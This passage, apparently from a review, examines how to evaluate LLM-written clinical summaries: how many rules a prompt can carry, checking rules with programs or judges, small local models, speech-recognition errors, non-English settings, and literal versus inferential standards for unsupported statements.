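Sonnet 5 scored 94% with ten rules but 24% with forty, even though the thirty extra rules were of the simpler kind. If its success rate per rule had stayed the same, it would have scored 77% with forty. The two Qwen models, which Eliav ran on his own hardware, are the most relevant to a clinic that cannot send records to an outside company. Even with ten rules, they failed on between a quarter and two-fifths of essays.

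No single number of rules is safe for every prompt, because rules differ so much in difficulty. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, found that GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy when each rule only replaced one word with another in meaningless text. He also describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a business report. With that many required words, most errors were omissions. A rule that nobody would act on is therefore worth deleting, since it can reduce compliance with the others.

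### From prompt to list of tests

Prompt writers can find vague rules by trying to write a test for each one. They can then sort the rules as *TellOnce* (2026) does for AI coding agents. A program can check simple rules, while a language model checks those that depend on meaning, given the evidence it needs. A clear rule with no reliable check stays in the prompt as guidance, and an ambiguous rule is removed until someone clarifies it.

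The table applies this approach to the telephone case, with two rules added to the original prompt. A "reader" is a person, or an LLM judge whose accuracy the evaluator has measured.

| Constraint | Kind | Test | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words, not counting headings | Length | Split the text at spaces and count | Program |
| Headings History, Examination, Allergies, Plan, in that order | Format | Each occurs once, in order, with no others | Program |
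| Nothing before "History" (added) | Format | The first characters are "History" | Program |
| Write "Not documented" if the transcript has nothing for a heading | Wording | No empty section, and no substitute such as "N/A" | Program |
| The same rule | Content | The transcript really has nothing for that heading | Reader |
| Use only information from the transcript | Content | Compare every statement with the transcript | Reader |
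| Keep the doctor's expressions of doubt (added) | Content | "Likely" and similar words qualify the same claims | Reader |

One sentence in a prompt can need two tests. A program can check that "Not documented" appears under Examination, but not whether the model overlooked a blood pressure reading in the transcript.

Even a word limit needs a definition of what counts as a word. The telephone summary's 62 words become 65 if the program splits at hyphens as well as spaces. The 51-word version without the invented examination would have exactly 50 if the model wrote "100mg" without a space. The prompt should state any counting rules the model needs, and the program should apply the same rules.

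"Be concise" and "include relevant history" cannot be checked as written. The first can become a word limit. The second needs a list of required items, such as current medication and allergies, and a reader still has to judge whether the note covers them correctly. *TellOnce* warns against changing a requirement just to make it easier to verify. For example, banning ten abbreviations does not make a letter understandable to a patient.

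*The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that code can check only what appears in the output. Nobody can tell from the note whether the model followed a process instruction such as "Read the whole transcript before writing." A better rule specifies a result that careful reading should produce, such as the final version of a plan that the doctor changed during the call.

Each check must itself be tested. The system in *TellOnce* generates examples that follow the rule, examples that violate it, and examples to which it does not apply, and activates a check only if it returns the expected result for all of them. Counting a note as a success when the rule does not apply would inflate the pass rate. For example, "Give the dose of every drug prescribed" does not apply to a consultation without a prescription.

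A program checks countable rules better than a language model does. Harada and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge answers written under ten instructions, and it passed 66% as fully compliant when only 21% were. For rules that need a judge, evaluators should consider asking about one rule at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judge models reported a violation less often when they saw a full set of 57 rules than when they saw the rule alone. The two procedures therefore give different failure rates, though this doesn't prove that the separate verdicts are more accurate.

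### A permitted answer for every silent source

When a required field has no permitted way to report missing information, the rules conflict, and the model has to invent an answer or break the format, as in Usman's test with required fields. A smoking-status menu therefore needs an option such as "not recorded", and every free-text heading needs an equivalent phrase.

A prompt may need more than one phrase for missing information. "Not documented" means that nobody discussed the subject, while "No known drug allergies" records the patient's answer. A third phrase, such as "Unclear in recording", would cover inaudible answers, and the scribe that turned one into an aspirin allergy could have written that instead. Fixed phrases for these cases also let a program count how often the model uses each one.

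Models can handle missing information well when the question is direct. Eliav gave five models a fictional encyclopaedia and asked for facts that it did not contain. None of the 5,760 answers invented one, but a model that declined every question would have scored just as well. In a related test, the question gave a false value and the encyclopaedia contained the true one. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of these questions when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but refused 90% of them at about 128,000. Most consultations are near the short end of that range, but a long hospital record may not be. A reader should therefore check some of the "Not documented" entries against the source, as well as the headings with text under them.

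### What prompt wording achieves

Reminders are the easiest remedy to apply. Mittal put a single formatting rule under a prominent label, ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it, and saw compliance rise to between 90% and 100%. But those prompts also dropped the original writing task, so the model had less to do, and the gain cannot be attributed to the wording alone. A cleaner comparison added only the reminder to prompts with one to five rules. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 points on average, but fell by 20 points or more in some combinations, though each combination had only ten prompts.

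The layout of the rules matters less than their number. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, prose, a table or a list with markdown symbols, and no layout consistently worked best. Moving the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Small changes in phrasing can matter. Kutomanov describes a test that counted a success only if the model handled several close variants of a prompt. Scores fell by 18% even for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 62% for others. An evaluator who edits a prompt after testing it should therefore run the tests again.

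Prompt wording can also reduce false content, but much of it remains. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, planted fabricated details in patient vignettes to see whether models would accept and elaborate on them. A prompt designed to discourage this cut the error rate from about 66% to 44%. The study did not test summarisation, where a faithful summary might repeat a planted detail because it is part of the source. The hallucination would lie in explaining or extending that detail.

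Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a similar design for orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist. They also sorted errors by severity, because a clinician would act differently on an invented citation than on an invented treatment protocol. A fall from 66% to 44% does not show which kind of error a prompt removed.

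More detailed instructions do not reliably improve summaries. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six open models summarise eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology under seven prompts. Asking for "a concise abstract" produced summaries less similar in meaning to the source than the single word "Summarise" did, and naming five sections made no significant difference to that similarity. Repeating one or two sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt raised word overlap, and randomly chosen sentences scored higher on average than the most relevant ones.

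Jaaouine and King use overlap with the source as a proxy for fewer hallucinations, but copying raises overlap and concision lowers it, whether or not the statements are true. No human checked the summaries for errors. The pilot was not clinical and did not measure hallucination directly, so it gives little reason to repeat parts of a transcript in a clinical prompt.

*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) is the closest study to clinical summarisation. Three models wrote summaries for patients from 500 synthetic menstrual-health tracking records, with fields such as cycle day, sleep and heart rate. The basic prompt asked for a friendly summary in simple language. The constrained prompt had five rules: use only the record, hedge when evidence is weak, suggest no diagnosis, keep important qualifiers, and avoid both alarm and false reassurance.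 Each table cell shows the average under the basic prompt, then under the constrained one.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Uncertain points stated as definite | Important fields omitted | US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 19% | 29% → 24% | 22% → 20% | 7.4 → 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% → 17% | 30% → 28% | 18% → 15% | 7.6 → 9.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 27% → 21% | 30% → 27% | 26% → 27% | 10.6 → 12.2 |

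The constraints reduced unsupported and overconfident claims for all three models, but the drop in overconfident claims was modest and partly due to how they were measured. Ayadi and colleagues counted a claim as definite if it lacked words such as "may" or "likely", and the constrained prompt told the models to hedge, so even a misplaced "may" would count as an improvement. Automatic tools produced all the scores, and no clinician or patient checked them.

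The increase in reading difficulty is easier to establish, because the grade formula depends only on sentence and word length. Its cause is less clear. The basic prompt specified "simple language", while the constrained one described the model as "a highly precise clinical summarization assistant", so the role may account for some of the difference. A third prompt added plain-language definitions of medical terms to the constrained one, and the reading grade rose slightly further for all three models. A clinic that writes for patients would need a separate reading-level constraint, which a program can test, and would have to check that simpler sentences still contain the doctor's "likely".

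## Small local models, poor input and languages other than English

The same prompt works better with some models than with others, and many clinics cannot use the best ones. Privacy rules may stop them from sending records to an outside company, the fees may be too high, or their internet connection may be unreliable. They can instead run an open-weight model on their own computer. Anyone may download such a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

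The memory on the computer's graphics card then limits the size of the model. With *N* billion parameters stored at *b* bits each, a model needs roughly

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory, and one with 13 billion needs 26 GB. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) used a 24 GB card, and therefore the 7-billion version of Llama-2 rather than the 13- or 70-billion versions. The source text also needs memory, which matters for long admissions. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so a larger model can fit. At 4 bits, 30 billion parameters need about 15 GB, but the rounding can reduce accuracy.

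### What a smaller model gets wrong

Small models make more unsupported statements. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered the conclusions of CT and MRI reports, for example by changing "mild" to "severe", and had six models rewrite them for patients, with no reference summaries. GPT-5 judged whether each summary contained a finding, description or recommendation that its source lacked. The table shows the share of summaries with such additions for five of the models, when the conclusions had been altered by changing words.

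| Model | Parameters | Detailed prompt | One-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | 28% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 35% | 36% |
| MedGemma | 27 billion | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 71% | 61% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. GPT-5 judged a model from its own developer, but a second judge, MedGemma, produced a ranking consistent with GPT-5's. The percentages come from altered reports, some of them medically odd, and depend on a judgement that radiologists find hard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5's agreement with each of two radiologists on hallucination was 0.52, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.46. The models also differ in age and training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

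Many of GPT-5-mini's additions were mild. Paschali and colleagues sorted 100 hallucinations from its summaries and found that 45 were unsupported follow-up recommendations and only two were invented diseases. They did not sort the small models' additions, which could be more or less serious.

The detailed prompt, which assigned a role and gave explicit instructions, reduced hallucination in Llama but increased it in Qwen. A clinic should therefore test its prompt on the model it will run, at the same quantisation.

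Weak models can add material even on a task much simpler than summarization. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could remove names, dates and other identifiers from British hospital records and change nothing else, so any addition was easy to see. Gemma-7B added material throughout, including an injury "sustained one month back" and treatment advice. With no worked examples, Llama-3-8B and the even smaller Phi-3-mini added explanations of the task and strings of punctuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no hallucination. All five models are now old, and newer small ones may do better.

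Model size also affects how well a model follows constraints. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that, on general text, larger Qwen2.5 models kept closer to a 100-word limit, and the two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, hallucinated more. Eliav's two Qwen models had trouble following ten rules, though they were several times larger than the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models that many clinics can run.

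### Splitting the task into steps

Better prompting can close part of the gap. In *TransXplainRRG*, Mondal, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes chest X-ray reports, then used general language models to rearrange the reports. The new order was tubes and other devices first, then the heart and the centre of the chest, then the lungs and surrounding structures. A radiologist graded 100 rearranged reports from each set-up.

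| Radiologist's grade | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, task split into steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 92 | 66 | 85 |
| Order wrong | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Finding added | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Finding missing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Critical abnormality missing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows results with prompt chaining, in which each prompt handles one part of the task and passes its output to the next. Chaining removed all 12 cases of added findings. The remaining gap of seven error-free reports between Llama and GPT-4-Turbo is small enough to be due to chance. On the easier task of keeping abnormal findings and deleting normal ones, the two models performed about equally without chaining, with 88 and 87 error-free reports.

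GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, so both models are old. The prompting methods included worked examples, so the scores are not strictly zero-shot. Mondal and colleagues refined their prompts on reports from the same test collection, which may have inflated the results. A second radiologist gave the same grade in 92% of cases. The lesson about splitting a task probably still holds for a small model, though each extra step takes time and gives the model another chance to leave something out.

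Fine-tuning on clinicians' own summaries can increase hallucination. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination count from about 29 (zero-shot) to 57. A likely reason is that physicians' own summaries contain unsupported facts, as Dua and colleagues found. Training on pairs of summaries, with a hallucination detector guiding the choice of the better one, cut the count to 15.

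### When the source is already wrong

A summary that is faithful to its source can still be false. A radiologist assessed 100 of Mondal and colleagues' X-ray reports before they were rearranged and considered only 34 free of clinical risk, mostly because findings or devices were missing or wrong. Even a perfect rearrangement of such a report would not correct those errors.

Speech recognition is a common source of input errors. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, tested a system at a hospital in Taiwan where nurses mix Mandarin with English medical terms. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each recording, and GPT-4o arranged the transcript under four headings: data, action, response and teaching. Tuning Whisper on nursing speech cut its error rate, counted in Chinese characters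 and English words, from 44.79% to 6.67%. The training material included about 24 hours of recordings from 525 nurses, about nine hours of synthetic speech and six hours of ward conversation, which is a lot for a small clinic to collect.

Su and colleagues then gave GPT-4o three transcripts of the same 327 recordings and measured the share of each note's claims that lacked support.

| Transcript given to GPT-4o | Average share of claims unsupported | Notes with any unsupported claim |
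|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 2.35% | 8.6% |
| Whisper, untuned | 8.98% | 20% |
| Whisper, tuned | 2.51% | 8.0% |

The metric compares every note with the human transcript, so it doesn't distinguish recognition errors from inventions. If a nurse says "38.5", Whisper writes "35.8" and GPT-4o copies 35.8 into the note, the metric counts a hallucination, just as it would if GPT-4o had made the temperature up. The increase of 6.6 percentage points with untuned Whisper therefore mixes copied errors with any inventions that the garbled text caused. The combined figure is still useful for patient safety, but it doesn't show whether to fix the recogniser or the summariser.

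Checking claims against the machine transcript as well would separate recognition errors from language model hallucinations. If only the machine transcript supports a claim, the error came from the recogniser. If neither transcript supports it, the language model hallucinated it. If only the human transcript supports it, the language model usually inferred the right word from a garbled one. Some such repairs probably happened here, since about 91% of claims passed even though nearly half of the untuned transcript was wrong. GPT-4o may also have left out passages it could not interpret, which this metric would not detect.

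GPT-4o graded its own notes, and Su and colleagues did not measure its grading accuracy against human reviewers. The comparison between transcripts is more reliable than the individual rates because GPT-4o graded all three.

Most clinics have only the machine transcript. Checking a summary's statements against that transcript will miss every recognition error the summary copied and penalise every one it corrected, so someone has to listen to a sample of the recordings, paying most attention to drug names, doses and numbers.

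Paschali and colleagues' altered reports raise a similar problem. They counted a miss when changing a word made no identifiable difference to the summary. GPT-5-mini missed 22.3% of changes to words expressing certainty and 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms. Either the model left the word out of both summaries, which loses detail, or it restored the more plausible word. Restoring it would correct a dictation error but would also remove a rare, true finding.

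Rabotin (2026) found that AI scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated English and Spanish consultations. Scribes can also attribute words to the wrong speaker and record a patient's complaint as a clinician's finding. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is a particular risk in India because relatives often speak for the patient, staff interrupt, rooms are noisy, and consultations last about two minutes.

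### Summaries in other languages

Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public collection of real Indian consultations for testing scribes. The only public Indian set for note generation in their survey has 156 simulated conversations in English, Hindi and Marathi. Translating an American set such as ACI-Bench would not fill the gap, because the conversations differ. In the Hindi conversations they analysed, interruptions occurred in 12% of turns, and 62% of clinicians' turns were directive. ACI-Bench had almost no interruptions, and 20% of clinicians' turns were directive.

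More data exist for Bengali, but not for clinical summarisation. *DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026) contains 557 hours of televised medical advice, including 1,515 calls from patients. Its tests cover the urgency of a case, the safety of advice and the recognition of medical terms. The closest dataset to clinical summarisation that it lists is a set of 2,350 health queries from a Bengali web forum.

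The best evidence on an African language comes from question answering. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked five locally run models and one leading commercial model 12 matched questions in English and Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines: 2 for correct, 1 for partial, 0 for wrong or unintelligible, and −1 for harmful.

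| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models (4 to 9 billion parameters) | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One commercial model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the others. One of them, MedGemma 4B, timed out on most Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa.

The drop may be smaller for summaries, because these questions required the model to recall medical knowledge, whereas a summary's facts are in the source. But a model that cannot produce Hausa text reliably, or answers in another language, will fail at summarising too. The study is small, and the raters often disagreed about which answers were harmful, although the second rater found the same large gap between local and commercial models. A clinic should add the output language to its list of constraints,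 since a program can at least check that.

*CLINIC* (2025) tests medical hallucination in 15 languages, including Hausa, Somali, Swahili, Nepali, Bengali and Hindi, but not in summaries. A review by Briva-Iglesias (2026) concludes that the performance of AI language tools in healthcare varies with language, accent, task and workflow. There appear to be no clinician-checked rates of unsupported statements in clinical summaries for any African or South Asian language. The results outside English come mainly from widely used languages such as Mandarin and Russian, and they can't be reliably converted into a rate for Hausa or Bengali.

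### Judges in other languages

An LLM judge may have the same weakness in a language as the summariser, so it may be a poor substitute when no clinician who reads that language has time to review summaries. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers on LLM judges, only 33 of which used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Results were inconsistent across these 33 papers, most of which relied on a single judge, and judges often overestimated quality in low-resource languages.

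A judge model can also score answers too low. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with native speakers' scores for language-tutoring answers in ten African languages. The speakers gave higher scores on most criteria, and the gap was larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for some other languages. An evaluator therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

Neither work measures how well a judge detects an unsupported drug or dose in a clinical summary. In the closest report, a company building scribes in India told Jaiswal and colleagues in an interview that its LLM evaluator had missed dosages, drug names and spoken numbers. This is one company's account, with no error rate, but those are the details a clinical check most needs to catch. Until someone measures a judge's accuracy in the local language, a passing result from it is weak evidence that a summary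 is safe.

### Scoring more reports than anyone can read

Programs can score a very large number of reports without an LLM judge, provided a reference exists. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation*, asked Chinese models to write diagnostic conclusions from the findings of 15,127 liver MRI reports. At two minutes each, reading one output per report would take a radiologist about 500 hours, and they tested many prompts. Their program compared each output with the radiologist's original conclusion and combined three scores:

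$$\text{total} = 0.4\,S + 0.2\,D + 0.4\,P$$

*S* measures similarity of meaning using whole-text vectors. *P* measures whether the diagnoses appear in the right order of priority. *D* is recall for diagnostic terms, the share of the reference's terms that also appear in the output.

*D* ignores additions. If the reference lists liver cancer and cirrhosis, and the model writes liver cancer, cirrhosis and metastases, *D* is still a perfect 1. The addition would lower precision, but Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't include precision. The formula also gives *D* the lowest weight, so a high total score is poor evidence that a model invents little.

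The scores are more useful for comparing prompts. With a role and a short task description, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.22 and Kimi-K2 scored 0.51. With full instructions but no worked examples, they scored 0.71 and 0.73 on a sample of 5,000 reports. These instructions included a ranked list of diagnoses, required checks and a set format. Adding 25 examples brought both models to only about 0.76 or 0.77. Part of the gain from instructions must come from matching the hospital's format, which raises the score. Both models have open weights but are far too large for an ordinary clinic's computer, and Wang and colleagues ran them through a cloud service.

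Two radiologists graded 100 of Kimi-K2's outputs for each of four prompts, and their ratings improved along with the automatic scores. This supports using the program to rank prompts, but doesn't show that it can find individual reports that need correcting.

At a second hospital, with 1,009 reports, the full instructions without examples scored 0.65 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.62 with Kimi-K2. Adapting the instructions to local terminology raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.70, but Wang and colleagues also changed the scoring program to accept more synonyms, so some of the improvement may come from that change. A hospital that adopts the method would need to build its own list of terms and synonyms and keep it fixed while comparing prompts.

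## Deciding what counts as an unsupported statement

A hospital's list of accepted synonyms determines which wordings a scoring program treats as correct. People and LLM judges who compare a summary with its source need similar guidance for harder cases. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's ibuprofen and orders a test for stomach bacteria, and the model's note lists a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease. One reviewer will call that an invention and another good note-writing, so the error rate depends on who reviews the note.

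An evaluator should therefore write the review standard before anyone reads an output. A team that reads the outputs first can easily choose the rule that favours the model it already prefers. Buyers have the same difficulty with suppliers' figures. Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England requires organisations adopting an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate but sets no standard for measuring it.

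### Literal and inferential standards

Under a literal standard, a statement is supported only if somebody said or wrote it in the source, even if in different words. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used this kind of standard in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Two doctors checked each sentence of 450 machine-written notes and labelled it a hallucination if they found no evidence for it in the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

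An inferential standard also accepts what a trained clinician could reasonably conclude from the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) argues for this standard and is the source of the ulcer case. The patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and has a father who had ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but a note with an empty assessment would be of little use to the next reader. If evaluators penalise inferred diagnoses, developers will favour models that leave sound reasoning out. The model's note also includes a plan to treat any bacterial infection without penicillin. Nobody said this in the consultation, but the patient had reported a penicillin rash, and the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin.

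The argument for a literal standard is that a note is also a record of what a particular doctor found and decided. A colleague who reads "Peptic ulcer disease" will assume that the doctor diagnosed it, when the doctor had stopped the ibuprofen, started a stomach-protecting drug and ordered tests without naming a disease. The colleague could infer an ulcer from the symptoms, but can't tell from the diagnosis alone who made that inference. Bahamonde (2026), a physician, makes the related point in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that a note should separate observed, inferred and verified information, and that unverified information is not necessarily false. A reviewer can mark the ulcer as unsupported and still think it likely.

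A clinic that wants inferences in its summaries could ask the model to label them, for example "Not stated by the doctor: possible peptic ulcer". The reviewer can then apply a literal standard to every unlabeled statement.

### Augnito's five tiers

Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software. They sort the statements in a note into five tiers.

| Tier | In the consultation | In the note | Verdict |
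|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Rewording, including a drug's generic name | "Pain after every meal"; Glucophage | Postprandial pain; metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
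| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

The hard boundary to draw is between tiers 3 and 4, and the example for tier 4 doesn't help. In that example, the patient reports no family history, which contradicts the note, so the error belongs in tier 5. A better example would be a note that gives a family history of bowel cancer when nobody had mentioned cancer.

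To test the two standards, Vachhani and colleagues had an LLM write notes for 100 anonymised transcripts and two LLM judges check the notes. The first judge had to flag every claim that the transcript did not explicitly state. The second followed inferential rules, looked up medical terms and drug names in a database, and flagged a claim only as a last resort. On average, the first judge flagged 35.2% of claims, the second flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the first judge's extra flags came from the design of the evaluation rather than from real errors.

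Matching averages are weak evidence for this, because the second judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge would flag about 91 and the annotators about 104. If all 91 are among the 104, the judge misses 13 errors. If the two sets don't overlap, it misses all 104 errors and raises 91 false alarms, but the averages are the same. The paper gives individual verdicts for only one transcript, and they compare the two judges with each other rather than with the annotators. It credits only one doctor with checking the notes by hand and reports no figure for agreement between annotators.

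The first judge was also a weak baseline. It rejected "emesis" because that word was not in the transcript, and lisinopril because the patient had used the trade name Zestril. Five of the ten disagreements listed for that transcript concern this kind of rewording, which a sensible literal standard would accept. Some of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% must therefore come from fixing crude word matching, but Vachhani and colleagues don't report how much. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study flagged only 1.47% of sentences. That rate isn't directly comparable, because the notes came from a different system and a sentence is not the same unit as a claim, but the doctors probably didn't read "evidenced in the transcript" as requiring identical words.

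A more serious worry is that the second judge accepts some unsupported statements. Its rules allow a standard phrase such as "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. It passed "Alert, in no acute distress" for the ulcer patient on that basis, although the transcript contains no vital signs. The same reasoning could lead it to accept the invented examination in the telephone case, since a soft abdomen with mild tenderness over the bladder fits a urinary tract infection well.

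Another of Augnito's rules should prevent this by requiring the judge to flag any procedure or test that the source does not mention. But Vachhani and colleagues also call it a mistake to flag an unmentioned blood test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, on the grounds that guidelines would recommend the test. The two positions conflict, and the second is risky because if a note records a test that nobody ordered, the next doctor may wait for the result.

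To show that the second judge still catches fabrications, Vachhani and colleagues give two examples, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the model's note that they print, but that note contains other unsupported details. It gives the patient's age as 54, which is not in the transcript, and lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which means a pack a day for 15 years. The patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years.

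They argue convincingly against word-for-word judging, but their case for accepting unlabelled inferences is much weaker because they did not count the false statements that the inferential rules allowed.

### The same candidates under a different instruction

Augnito changed the judge's instructions and gave it a database at the same time. Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of the instruction. They took 115 notes containing 1,295 candidate errors from their census of three commercial scribes and reviewed those candidates again with the same model, evidence and settings.

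The original instruction told the reviewing model to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. Acceptable grounds included paraphrase, documentation convention, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. The replacement told the model to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. Fox and colleagues call the first instruction strict and the second lenient. These names can mislead, because the "strict" instruction accepts fewer candidates as errors and so produces the lower error rate. The table calls the two instructions "refute" and "sign-off".

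| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows differ only in the instruction. The sign-off review kept all 134 errors that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude under the same instruction. Adding the second reviewer and the tiebreak changed the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point compared with Claude alone.

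Fox and colleagues write that neither figure is the true rate. Nobody has independently established how many of the 1,295 candidates were errors, and the two instructions set different standards. One identifies errors that nobody could reasonably defend, and the other identifies passages that a reviewer would want changed. Clinicians accepted all 13 refuted candidates in the census samples, which weakly suggests that ordinary clinical judgement is closer to the sign-off instruction. All four rates also exclude any error the original search missed.

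The instructions differ in at least three respects: whether a statement is acceptable if it can be inferred, whether trivial errors count, and what the reviewer should do when in doubt. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap of almost 70 points. A written standard should settle each separately.

Changing the standard also affects some kinds of error more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose from 4.3% under the panel to 88.5% under the sign-off instruction. Across the census, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidates about a wrong dose or measurement but only 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite. Checking the status of a plan against the transcript takes more judgement than checking a dose, so an instruction to refute when uncertain removes more of the candidates about plans or possibilities.

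The method for deciding what counts as unsupported can affect which model a clinic chooses. The panel upheld a share of candidates about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the sign-off instruction, the share was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worse scribes swapped places in the ranking.

### Sentences, claims and notes

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. This looks far better than the census figure of 31.3%, but the census counted notes, and a note has many sentences. Theirs averaged about 29. If 1.5% of sentences contain an error, a note has 30 sentences, and errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one is

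$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. The figure would be lower if errors cluster in a few bad notes, and they did cluster here. One of the 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tried, which broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes.

By the same formula, if 9.1% of claims are unsupported, as in Augnito's result, about 94% of notes with 30 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. A rate of 9.1% of claims can therefore be much worse than a rate of 31.3% of notes.

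Denominators can also distort a comparison within one study. Asgari and colleagues report omissions as 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations as 1.47% of note sentences. The first percentage is a little over twice the second, but there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note (3.8 versus 0.42).

The share of notes with at least one unsupported statement is the most useful main figure for a clinic, because clinicians sign whole notes. A note with one such statement counts the same as a note with ten, so evaluations should also report the average number per note.

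### Grading severity

An invented allergy and an invented weekday each count as one unsupported statement, so the standard also needs a severity grade. Asgari and colleagues called a hallucination major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They classified 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, so at most 19% of the notes contained a major one. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians used a finer scale, scoring errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 by the harm they could cause if left uncorrected.

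Finer scales are harder to apply. Fox and colleagues used three grades: critical, supporting (the error makes the record worse but does not change what happens next) and peripheral. Two clinicians regraded 32 findings between them, matched the original grade in 25 and never differed from it by more than one step. However, when they differed from the original, one clinician always chose a more severe grade and the other always chose a milder one. Two grades are probably enough when clinician time is limited.

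Reviewers should decide whether the source supports a statement before they grade how serious any error is. If they discard minor errors first, the reported rate depends on a severity threshold that readers can't see. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that published a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted only major or critical gaps as defects.

### Clinicians' notes under the same standard

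Even a well-defined rate needs a comparison, because clinicians' notes also contain statements that a reviewer would flag. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated the AI scribe made by Suki, where several of them worked. For each of 97 recorded outpatient visits, a specialist who had not been present wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Reviewers who did not know which note was which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes.

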